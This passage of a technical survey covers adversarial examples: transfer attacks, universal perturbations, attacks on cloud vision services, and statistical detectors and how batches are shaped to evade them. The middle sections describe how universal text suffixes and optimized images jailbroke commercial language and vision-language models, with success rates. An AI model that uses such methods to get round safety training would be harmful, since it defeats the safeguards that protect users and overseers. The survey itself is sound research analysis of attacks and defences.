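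The learner therefore still needs only one example to defend against attackers who don't have the training sample. The same 4% guarantee holds if the attacker has all but one of the training examples, because the learner can build a classifier from the missing example alone.

This is some reason to think it matters that Tramèr and colleagues' attackers used the target's own training set. In the Gaussian model, whether the attacker has that set makes the difference between an error of 4% and one of 50%. Deep networks on photographs may behave quite differently, and none of these experiments compares surrogates trained on the target's data with surrogates trained on separate data. If the difference is large, tests with shared training data overstate the danger from an attacker who lacks that data. PubDef's tests may well do this, because its attacker is assumed not to know the training set,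 but public CIFAR-10 models are generally trained on the same 50,000 images as PubDef.

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even against a white-box attacker. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the pixels kept the error of a network trained without adversarial examples to at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees before attacking, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and a leading adversarially trained one.

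## Fixed attacks on commercial image services and language models

The attackers described so far mostly computed a new perturbation for every image, and many knew roughly what kind of network they were attacking. A commercial service hides its network and training data, and sometimes its list of possible labels. The success of a fixed attack on such a service depends partly on how much the attacker must decide in advance. The strictest commitment is to add the same pattern to every image.

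### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for ImageNet classifiers. For a classifier $k$, they looked for a pattern $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P_{x \sim D}\big(k(x + v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. It differs slightly from an error rate because the original prediction may already have been wrong. Each pattern was built from 10,000 training images and tested on 50,000 others, and it could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns for six networks had fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7%.

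Each pattern was fixed before it was tested on the 50,000 test images, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for its fooling rate. The inequality gives no useful bound for the 10,000 images used to build the patterns, because the attacker could tune the patterns freely on them. Surprisingly, this tuning helped very little, since fooling rates on those images were at most 1.9 points higher than on new ones. A single pattern can be fitted only slightly to each of 10,000 images. Even a pattern built from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

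Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each pattern to images bound for the other five networks.

| Pattern computed on | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

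The 30 transferred rates average 52%. Only four exceed 70%, all between networks of similar design (VGG-F and CaffeNet, and VGG-16 and VGG-19). Each row gives the rates for one pattern. Shuffling the training images produces a quite different pattern for the same network, and that pattern's rates could differ.

*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computed universal patterns from the networks alone, without any images, and reported an average transfer rate of 41.31% over five networks.

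Training on fixed patterns helps only a little against an attacker who adapts to the trained model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images altered with a pool of ten patterns, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The new pattern fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

### A generator trained on comics or X-rays

An attacker can also fix in advance a function that alters each image differently. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network $G$ that takes an image and returns an altered version. In the notation used earlier, $A(x, y, u)$ is $G(x)$ clipped to within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and it uses neither the label nor random numbers. During training, a pretrained classifier with frozen parameters scores both the clean and the altered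 image, and the generator learns to widen the gap between the two scores. The training images need not resemble the images the generator will later alter.

Their abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% on ImageNet photographs for generators trained on other kinds of picture. In those tests the frozen classifier was an ImageNet network, such as VGG-16 as the surrogate for an attack on VGG-19, so only the generator's training pictures came from outside ImageNet. A stricter test used ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. This attacker had no ImageNet model, images or list of labels. The table gives fooling rates on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, in that order, for three budgets in pixel steps.

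| Generator's training images | Budget 10 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 23.6% / 17.1% | 33.8% / 23.3% | 61.1% / 39.9% |
| Comics | 48.5% / 31.8% | 67.8% / 50.4% | 87.9% / 71.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% / 20.5% | 62.1% / 31.8% | 88.1% / 59.5% |

The generator trained on X-rays beat random noise on DenseNet-121 by only 3.5 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget. At the largest budget, random noise alone changed VGG-19's prediction on 61% of images, so the size of the perturbation explains much of the 88%.

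With an ImageNet surrogate, a fixed generator can do better than a per-image attack. Naseer and colleagues attacked three ensemble-trained Inception networks using only Inception v3 as surrogate and a budget of 16. Their best generator fooled the networks on an average of 81.7% of images, compared with 43.8% for Dong and colleagues' blurred attack. Naseer and colleagues call this an absolute gain of 86.5%, but that is the relative increase, and the absolute gain is 38 percentage points. The generator was not entirely fixed in advance, because they chose how long to train it and how much to smooth its output after measuring success on adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues made the same mild adaptation.

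### Four cloud services

In laboratory tests, an attacker can count on the target having familiar labels and a familiar design. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested attacks without those advantages on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud). They trained surrogate models on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, depth, pretraining and training data. Combining these surrogates with nine attack algorithms gave 180 settings. They altered the same 200 photographs in each setting, producing 36,000 images. They also tested attacks on gender classification, which Google did not offer.

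A cloud service returns several labels with confidence scores, and its labels rarely match ImageNet's. For example, it may label a photograph of a baseball "sports". So Mao and colleagues listed by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They recorded how often the service returned no correct label, and how often it returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The averages below cover all the ResNet surrogates.

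| Service | No correct label | Surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first because the wrong label may appear alongside the right one. The first column also includes photographs that a service would have mislabelled without an attack, so its figures are upper limits on the attacks' own effect. In the gender tests, the average success rate ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

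These rates are far below those for public ImageNet networks. They describe an attacker who picks a setting at random and never checks whether it works, so they are a fair measure of a non-adaptive adversary with no experience. Experience helps somewhat. An attacker could learn from the paper, without querying the target, that a single-step attack raised the rate of missing correct labels by about 7 points over its multi-step version. But Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error, and an attacker who runs those trials on the target service is adapting to its responses.

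The averages are also less precise than they would be with 36,000 independent images. All the altered images come from 200 originals, so the margin is 9.6 points, as in the earlier example with 50 copies of each image. The paper reports standard errors of about 0.4 points because its regression treats every combination of settings as a separate observation. Comparisons between services are more reliable, since all four received the same images, but Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services from ten classes and a hand-made list of labels.

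Several laboratory findings failed to carry over:

- Earlier work had found that simpler surrogates give better attacks. On the cloud services, the depth of a ResNet made no difference for object classification, and among VGG networks the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about 8 points.
- Earlier work had also found that attacks from VGG networks transfer widely while others rarely leave their own family. No architecture dominated on the cloud services.
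- Making the surrogate more certain of its wrong answer, as measured by the gap between its raw scores, often did not help.

The finding that single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones held, but the claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer was too strong, as the second column of the table shows.

### One suffix for every request

A universal pattern can also be made for text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes a chatbot comply when added to the end of a harmful request. An input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. They fitted each suffix to 25 requests on two or four open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested it on 388 other requests to commercial models.

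| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, fitted to four models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The middle row is the cleanest measurement of a fixed attack because Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss on the open models, without using results from the commercial models. For PaLM-2, however, they sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any complied. They also report results for suffixes fitted to Vicuna alone, such as 34.5% on GPT-4, but for each target they tried two suffixes and reported the better result.

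The attack in the bottom row tries three suffixes and a concatenation of all three, stopping when one works. Stopping early uses the model's answers, as a query attack does, but an attacker who sent all four every time without reading the answers would succeed on the same requests. The gain over the middle row therefore comes from extra attempts, and a defender can remove it by limiting attempts, without knowing anything about the suffixes.

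Fitting a suffix too closely to the surrogates made it less effective on other models. Success on those models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates did not worsen. The commercial models in the table are now several generations old, so the success rates don't describe current models.

### Images sent to vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. An encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a connecting layer passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. Attackers can alter pixels far more finely than words, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer at least as well as Zou and colleagues' suffixes.

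Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open vision-language models, optimizing each image to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The image always worked on the model it was made for, including on new requests, but almost never on another model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimizing an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing against one. The resulting images worked on all eight models but on no model outside the group.

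They then tested whether the attack transferred between near-copies of a model. Another language model graded how harmful and helpful the answers were. For models that started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training of the attacked model weakened the effect. After three passes over the data instead of one, the score had fallen to about 40% with the attack image, compared with about 30% with an ordinary image. An attacker with eight models closely related to the target could reach nearly the maximum score, but an outsider attacking a commercial model will rarely have them.

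The one exception was when the target's developers had trained the connecting layer by itself before training it together with the language model. In that case, even jailbreak images made using eight close relatives of the target did not transfer. This suggests that a jailbreak image depends on the details of how the language model processes the encoder's features, and that sharing an encoder therefore helps little.

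Schaeffer and colleagues said that transferable image jailbreaks might still exist, and *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports some. Images optimized on the open model Qwen-VL, with a large budget of 32 pixel steps, produced unsafe answers an average of 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates varied widely between sets of requests, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini. An earlier attack averaged between 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models. *Seeing No Evil* counts as a success any answer that a safety classifier flags as unsafe, while Schaeffer and colleagues' score also requires the answer to be useful to the person asking.

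Transfer works much better when the attacker only wants the model to misreport what is in the picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also found that models that reason at length before answering were no more robust than ordinary ones, possibly because both kinds share vision components and the reasoning happens only in text.

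In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) alter one image until several open encoders give it features close to those of a second image they have chosen. A person still sees the first image, but the target model is meant to describe the second. They compute the altered image without using any information from the target model. Jia and colleagues show examples of commercial models giving descriptions related to the second image, and report that the attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

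This kind of attack only has to cause an error in the encoder, whereas a jailbreak image has to make the language model act against its training. That difference probably explains most of the contrast with Schaeffer and colleagues' results. As of October 2026, fixed images can still make commercial models misdescribe a picture. The evidence that images optimized on an open model can elicit harmful answers is weaker and comes from commercial models released in 2024.

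Other fixed jailbreaks, which combine images and text, do work on recent models. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran one static attack set on nine open and six closed models. An attack called MML was the most effective on almost all of them, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to it. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to another attack, CSDJ, which was less effective on the open models. An attacker who chose the attack that worked best on open models would therefore have chosen badly against Opus, and would have learned this by trying each attack once on Opus.

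### Why some attacks transfer

The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn to rely on similar features, so a change that disrupts a feature in one disrupts it in the other. Naseer and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether training data or architecture matters more. They attacked a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, using a budget of 10 and a generator trained on paintings. The fooling rate was 29.0% when the surrogate was ChexNet, which has the same architecture as the target but was trained on X-rays. It was 75.2% with ResNet-152, which has a different architecture but was trained on ImageNet. Random noise gave 17.1%. ChexNet also performs a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but sharing the target's architecture did not make up for the differences in data and task.

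*Markpainting* (2021) studied attacks on networks that fill in missing parts of images and found that the attacks transferred better between networks that shared either training data or architecture. When the architecture stayed the same but the training data changed, the attacks weakened to varying degrees. This is some evidence for the suspicion, raised earlier about ensemble training and PubDef, that tests with shared training data make attacks look stronger than they are.

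As Naseer and colleagues trained their generator longer against an ordinary network, its attacks succeeded increasingly often on other ordinary networks but less often on adversarially trained ones. This fits Dong and colleagues' observation that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do.

However, "similar" is hard to define. Pretraining made Mao and colleagues' surrogates about 5% more accurate, and so presumably more like the cloud services' own models. It raised the rate at which the services made the same mistake as the surrogate by 2 percentage points, but slightly lowered the rate at which they made any mistake. Earlier researchers had found that even inaccurate surrogates yield attacks that transfer, which casts doubt on the idea that transfer requires two models to have the same boundaries between classes.

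Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offer a way out. They assume that natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier with two classes learns which side of the surface belongs to which class, and also learns the approximate shape $G$ of the surface itself. Its score, whose sign gives the predicted class, is

$$f(x) = f_b(x) \cdot \frac{r - d(x, G)}{r + d(x, G)},$$

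where $f_b$ separates the classes, $d(x, G)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface and $r$ is a constant. On the surface the fraction equals 1. At a distance of $1.5r$ it equals $-0.2$, so an image with $f_b = 0.8$ gets a score of $-0.16$ and the wrong label. Two models that have learned the same surface both change their answers there, even if one of them separates the classes badly.

The theory also suggests why transfer attacks succeed less often than query attacks. Where the surface bends sharply, every point within the attacker's budget may be close to it, and then no perturbation can make both models err in this way. Chen and Liu assume the change of sign in their definition of a classifier. They show what would follow if networks had this geometry, but do not establish how closely real networks match it.

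Some apparent transfer between models does not depend on features they share. In Mao and colleagues' tests, attack success correlated with the total size of the perturbation over all pixels (its $L_2$ norm) at above 0.8, much more strongly than with the largest change to any one pixel. They then moved every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of its range, drawing new noise until the surrogate misclassified the image or 1,000 tries had passed. This method used no gradients, but its misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS were higher than those of many gradient-based attacks. An untargeted transfer rate therefore means little unless the same test includes random noise of equal size. This is less of a problem for tests of targeted attacks like Jia and colleagues', because noise is very unlikely to make a model describe one particular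 other picture.

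## Statistical tests on adversarial images

An attack that fools a classifier on many images changes the distribution those images come from, even if nobody can see the change in any single image. A defender who receives images in batches could therefore compare each new batch with clean images and reject it if the two seem to come from different distributions. Gao and colleagues describe a company that buys labelled data from many annotators, some of whom a competitor has paid to secretly submit adversarial images.

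### Comparing two batches

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the width $\sigma$ determines how close two images must be to count as similar. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent clean images, and let $z$ and $z'$ be independent draws from the distribution of the incoming images. Then

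$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(z, z')] - 2E[k(x, z)].$$

This is the average similarity within each distribution minus the average similarity between them. It is zero if the distributions are the same and, for the Gaussian kernel, positive otherwise. The defender estimates it by averaging over pairs of images in the two batches.

Even two clean batches rarely give an estimate of exactly zero, so the defender needs a threshold. The permutation test gets one from the images themselves:

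1. Compute the estimate $a$ for the two batches.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new batches of the original sizes.
3. Compute the estimate for the new batches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise an alarm if $a$ exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

If the incoming images are clean and iid, all the pooled images are iid from $D$. The original division into batches is then statistically equivalent to a random one, so $a$ is equally likely to have any rank among the computed values. It is in the top 5% only 5% of the time, regardless of the kernel, the batch size or $D$.

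This argument fails if the incoming images depend on one another. Suppose the incoming batch contains four copies of each of 125 clean photographs, and the defender compares it with 500 unrelated clean photographs. Each image on its own is a draw from $D$, so the distributions do not differ. But every incoming image has three other copies in its batch, which raises the average similarity there. Shuffling sends about half of these matching pairs to opposite batches, where they lower the estimate. The pairs that stay together raise it, and on average the two effects cancel. If copies have similarity 1 and unrelated photographs average 0.5, the copies add 0.003 to $a$ and nothing to the average shuffled value. With batches of 500, chance typically moves the estimate by less than that, so the test will often raise a false alarm.

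### Why the test missed attacks

Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test for detecting adversarial images in 2017, using a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. Carlini and Wagner reported the same year that it usually failed to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and confirmed the failure. They attributed it to the choice of kernel, its untuned width, and dependence among the adversarial images.

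A rough calculation shows that a Gaussian kernel on pixels is weak at detecting attacked images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the squared distance between two unrelated images is typically around 384. An attack that moves every number by 8/255 adds about 3 to the squared distance between a clean image and an attacked one, and about 6 to the squared distance between two attacked images. If the kernel width $\sigma$ is set so that unrelated clean images have a similarity of 0.368, $\text{MMD}^2$ between clean and attacked images is about 0.00002. Chance differences between two clean batches of 500 are probably more than ten times larger.

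The same perturbation has a much larger effect inside the classifier, since it has to change the prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore built a kernel that also compares the outputs of the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on natural images. For large batches, the chance of detecting a difference depends mainly on the ratio of $\text{MMD}^2$ to the standard deviation of its estimate, so they chose the kernel settings that maximized this ratio. They tuned the kernel on one part of the data and tested on the rest, because a kernel fitted to separate two particular batches could separate them even if both were clean.

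Of the tests compared, the new one had the highest detection rate against all six attacks. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Two tests that borrowed features from earlier detectors flagged natural images far more than 5% of the time, so a high detection rate from either would have meant little. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues later found, in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (2022), that Gao and colleagues' test detected three standard attacks every time with only 30 to 50 adversarial images.

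The test also worked when the attacker used a different network from the one that supplied the features. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer between the networks.

### Dependence among attacked images

Gao and colleagues built two datasets in which the attacked images depend on one another. The first was the set of attacked training images described earlier, and its dependence score rose by up to 13%. For the second, they ran Square, a query attack based on random search, four times on each CIFAR-10 test image, and the score rose by up to 14%.

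However, the repetition in the second dataset can hardly affect the score. The score is calculated by pairing off the images in two random groups, and the chance that two paired images come from the same photograph is below 1 in 10,000. The four versions of a photograph are also most alike at the smallest budget, yet the score there was only 0.9% above the natural level. The rise probably comes mostly from the changed appearance of the images.

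Gao and colleagues then compared batches that both came from the same attacked data, using a permutation test with a tuned Gaussian kernel. There was no difference to find, so the test should have raised an alarm 5% of the time, but it did so more often on both datasets. The excess must depend on how they formed the batches. If they had randomly split a pool of images in two, the permutation test would give 5% false alarms however strongly the images depend on one another, because the original split would be random. The rate can exceed 5% when related images tend to land in the same batch, as in the example with 125 photographs.

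Dependence between images also can't explain why the early tests missed attacks, because near-copies in an attacked batch make a correct alarm more likely. Under the defender's null hypothesis, the incoming images are clean and iid, so the permutation test has the right false-alarm rate regardless of what attacked images are like. The 5% false-alarm guarantee is mainly at risk when clean images depend on one another, as frames from one video do.

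To repair the false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, a method used for time series. It leaves every image in place and multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights. The weight at position $t$ is

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\, W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/l}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal numbers. After subtracting the average weight, the procedure multiplies the term for positions $i$ and $j$ by $W_i W_j$. Drawing new weights many times gives a range of values that the estimate might take if the distributions were equal. Neighbouring positions have correlated weights, so dependence between neighbouring images also affects these reference values, whereas shuffling would break it up. With this change, the false-alarm rate on both datasets returned to about 5%.

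The theory behind the wild bootstrap assumes that dependence fades with distance along the sequence. Training images attacked through one model have no natural order, and the first can depend on the last as much as on the second. Gao and colleagues set $l$ to 0.2, the value that brought the false-alarm rate on natural images closest to 5%. At this value, neighbouring weights are almost independent, with a correlation of $e^{-5}$, which is less than 1%. The theory does not explain why the wild bootstrap worked in these experiments.

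When Gao and colleagues combined the bootstrap with two older kernels, the resulting tests still detected attacks less well than the test using the classifier's features, so the bootstrap was not the source of the better detection either.

### Batches shaped to pass the test

The detection rates so far are for attackers who ignore the test. An attacker who knows about the test can try to make the whole batch look natural. Gao and colleagues tried this against a version of their test with fixed settings, altering images both to fool the classifier and to lower the test statistic. Only 61% of the images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and the full test still detected them. Gao and colleagues argued that an attacker cannot prepare for the full test because the defender tunes the kernel on part of the batch after the batch arrives.

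Kaya and colleagues showed that tuning the kernel late is not enough protection. Their statistical indistinguishability attack alters a batch of images together, so that the classifier's internal features have nearly the same distribution as for natural images. If the whole feature distribution matches, even a newly tuned kernel can detect little difference. In tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 gave 97% of the altered images the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Gao and colleagues' test flagged only 6% of batches of 300 images for that network, close to its false-alarm rate, and 28% for a VGG-16.

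This adversary adapts to the drawn sample, because the change to one image depends on the others in the batch. Seeing the whole sample helps because the test evaluates the batch as a whole. An earlier attack changed each image separately, moving its features towards those of one natural image. It evaded detectors that examine images one at a time, but for most layers, a test on that layer's features flagged over 60% of the attack's batches of 100 images. The two attacks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the images jointly.

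In principle, a non-adaptive adversary could also pass a statistical test. If a fixed perturbation function produced wrong labels while keeping the distribution of features the same as under $D$, the altered images would be iid and no test on those features could detect them, however large the batch. The batches that Kaya and colleagues made did not match the feature distribution that closely. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 78% of batches when it had 1,000 altered images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing.

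The attack was also easier to detect when the attacker had to compute it on a surrogate model. When the surrogate and the target were separate ResNet-50 networks, only 46% of the images succeeded, and the best single-layer test flagged 84% of batches of 100. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target, 97% of the images succeeded and the best single-layer test flagged only 3% of such batches. An ordinary transfer attack with a success rate similar to the surrogate attack's was even easier to detect, and the best single-layer test flagged every batch of 50. Shaping the batch therefore helps an attacker without access to the target, but mainly against defenders who test small batches.

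In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked the tests directly, without involving an image classifier. They took two ordinary sets of images from different distributions and slightly altered one set to hide the difference. The table shows how often tests on batches of 500 images still detected the difference.

| Test | MNIST, before / after attack | CIFAR-10, before / after attack |
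|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 90.4% / 10.2% | 100% / 27.9% |
| MMD, kernel based on a neural network | 100% / 8.7% | 100% / 18.7% |
| Alarm if any of six tests raises one | 100% / 21.3% | 100% / 42.9% |
| MMD, neural-network kernel trained on attacked pairs | 100% / 98% | 100% / 91% |

The third row overstates the benefit of combining tests, because six tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each could have a combined rate of up to 30%. The kernel in the last row was trained on attacked pairs, much as a classifier is in adversarial training. The test using it worked well on images but not on particle-physics data, where it detected 53% of differences without an attack and 23% with one. When the attacker knew the defender's types of test but had to train surrogate versions of them, the combination of six detected 75% of differences on MNIST, up from 21%.

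### Checking whether a model depends on its test set

Adversarial examples can also help test whether a model is independent of the images used to measure its error. Researchers have reused public test sets such as ImageNet's for years and published the models that scored well. If this process has fitted the models to those images, their reported error rates are too low. Checking this directly would require new images from exactly the same distribution, which are rarely available.

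Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, propose a check that needs only the original test set. It alters the test images with a known perturbation function $A$, then corrects for the shift in distribution. For a model $h$ and altered images $x_i' = A(x_i, y_i)$, the corrected error estimate is

$$\hat{R}_A(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i') \ne y_i]\; w(x_i'), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p_A(x)}.$$

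$p$ is the density of clean images, $p_A$ is the density of altered ones, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The rule may use full knowledge of $h$. If $h$ is independent of the test images, the altered images are iid from $D_A$, and the weights turn an average over $D_A$ back into an average over $D$, so the estimate's expected value is the model's error rate on clean data.

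Suppose there are only four possible images, all equally likely and all slight shifts of one another, and the model misclassifies one of them. The rule $A$ maps all four images to that one. Its probability rises from 1/4 to 1, so its weight is 1/4. Each image in a fresh test set then contributes a value of exactly 1/4 to the average, so the corrected estimate always equals the true error rate of 25%. The ordinary test error also averages 25%, but varies from sample to sample.

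Suppose developers have tuned the model to a test set that contains only the three images it gets right. The ordinary test error is then 0%, but the corrected estimate is still 25%, and this difference is the evidence of overfitting.

The method depends on three conditions. The alteration must not change an image's correct label, or the mistakes would not be real ones. It must leave misclassified images alone, which keeps the weight of every mistake at 1 or below and makes the corrected estimate no more variable than the ordinary one. It must also move each image only to another with the same density under $D$. Nobody knows the density of photographs, but under this last condition it cancels out of the weight, leaving

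$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + n(x)},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of other images that the rule moves onto the misclassified image $x$.

For ImageNet, Werpachowski and colleagues used a rule that shifts a correctly classified photograph by up to five pixels in each direction, choosing the shift that causes the most confident mistake. If no shift causes a mistake, the rule leaves the photograph unchanged. They found $n(x)$ by checking every nearby shift. Small shifts should barely change how likely an ImageNet photograph is, because the dataset's collectors did not require objects to be centred. The method does not suit MNIST or CIFAR-10, because their objects are centred or nearly so.

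To decide whether a disagreement is too large to be chance, they subtract each image's contribution to the ordinary error from its contribution to the corrected one. If the model is independent of the test set, these differences are iid with mean zero, and they always lie between $-1$ and $1/2$. Let $\bar{T}$ be their average and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ their sample variance. The test rejects independence at level $\delta$ if

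$$|\bar{T}| > \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2 \ln(3/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{4.5\ln(3/\delta)}{m}.$$

Computing the difference for each image matters because the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. A cruder test, which computed a separate margin of error for each estimate, failed to reject independence at 95% confidence even on the model's own training images.

The first experiment used artificial data with a known density and a model trained on half of its own test set. The method reliably detected the model's dependence on the test set, but only for medium-sized perturbations. Very small perturbations hardly change the model's answers, and very large ones move images to places where clean images almost never occur, so the resulting mistakes get weights near zero.

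On ImageNet, the test correctly rejected independence between a VGG-16 network and its 1,271,167 training images with 99.9994% confidence. For the same network and the public test set, the p-value was 0.96, which is no evidence of overfitting. A combined test on 120 separately trained ResNet-50 networks gave a p-value of 1.

These results are only weak evidence that the models do not depend on the public test set. When Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to random subsets of the training images about as large as the test set, it failed to detect the models' known dependence on those images. They acknowledge that the test may be too weak at this size. They give two other reasons to doubt that overfitting occurred: the test set is large, and training on ImageNet was expensive for years, so researchers tried relatively few designs.

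A rejection can also be misleading. If small shifts slightly change how likely a photograph is, the two estimates will disagree even for an independent model, and a sample of over a million images can detect a very small disagreement. A clean control would require a million new photographs from the same source, and these do not exist.

A stronger attack might make the test more sensitive. Even on the full training set, random shifts and shifts to the nearest mistake failed to reveal the dependence, while shifts to the most confident mistake revealed it. But most strong attacks change images in ways that make the weights impossible to compute, and Werpachowski and colleagues describe finding suitable perturbations as the hardest part of the method.

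## Repeating one mistake

In the statistical tests above, dependence between images mostly disturbed false-alarm rates. An attacker can also create dependence on purpose by finding one input that a classifier gets wrong and sending it repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need to alter the input.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary examples, such as images from a public test set, until the model errs. None of the defences the paper surveys prevents this, because all of them make some errors on ordinary test data. In 2019 Goodfellow, a co-author, worked out what happens if the attacker resubmits the mistake for as long as the model stays in service.

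### The error rate under attack

Let $r$ be a deterministic model's error rate on natural examples, and let the attacker make $m$ submissions in total. The first mistake takes $1/r$ submissions on average, and every later submission repeats it. Goodfellow therefore puts the error rate under attack at

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

With $r = 2\%$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the attacker waits 50 submissions on average, and the error rate is about 99.5%. For any $r$ above zero, the error rate approaches 100% as $m$ grows.

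The formula treats the wait as if it always equalled its average, which is harmless only when $1/r$ is much smaller than $m$. Goodfellow also uses it to ask how accurate a model must be to hold the attacked error rate to 5% over 10,000 submissions, and gets an $r$ of roughly 0.0001. The average wait is then close to 10,000 submissions, but a lucky attacker finds a mistake much sooner and has thousands of submissions left. The exact average is easy to compute. Submission $j$ causes an error if the model has made a mistake by then, which has probability $1 - (1-r)^j$. Averaging over all $m$ submissions gives

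$$\tilde{r} = 1 - \frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{rm}.$$

| Natural error rate $r$ | Attacked error rate, simple formula | Attacked error rate, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.02% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| 0.0105% | 5.0% | 38.2% |
| 0.001% | below zero | 4.8% |

Keeping the attacked error rate to 5% therefore requires an $r$ of about 0.00001, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure. This strengthens his argument. He thinks that on many tasks even the best possible classifier would err far more often than once in 10,000 examples, so no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure.

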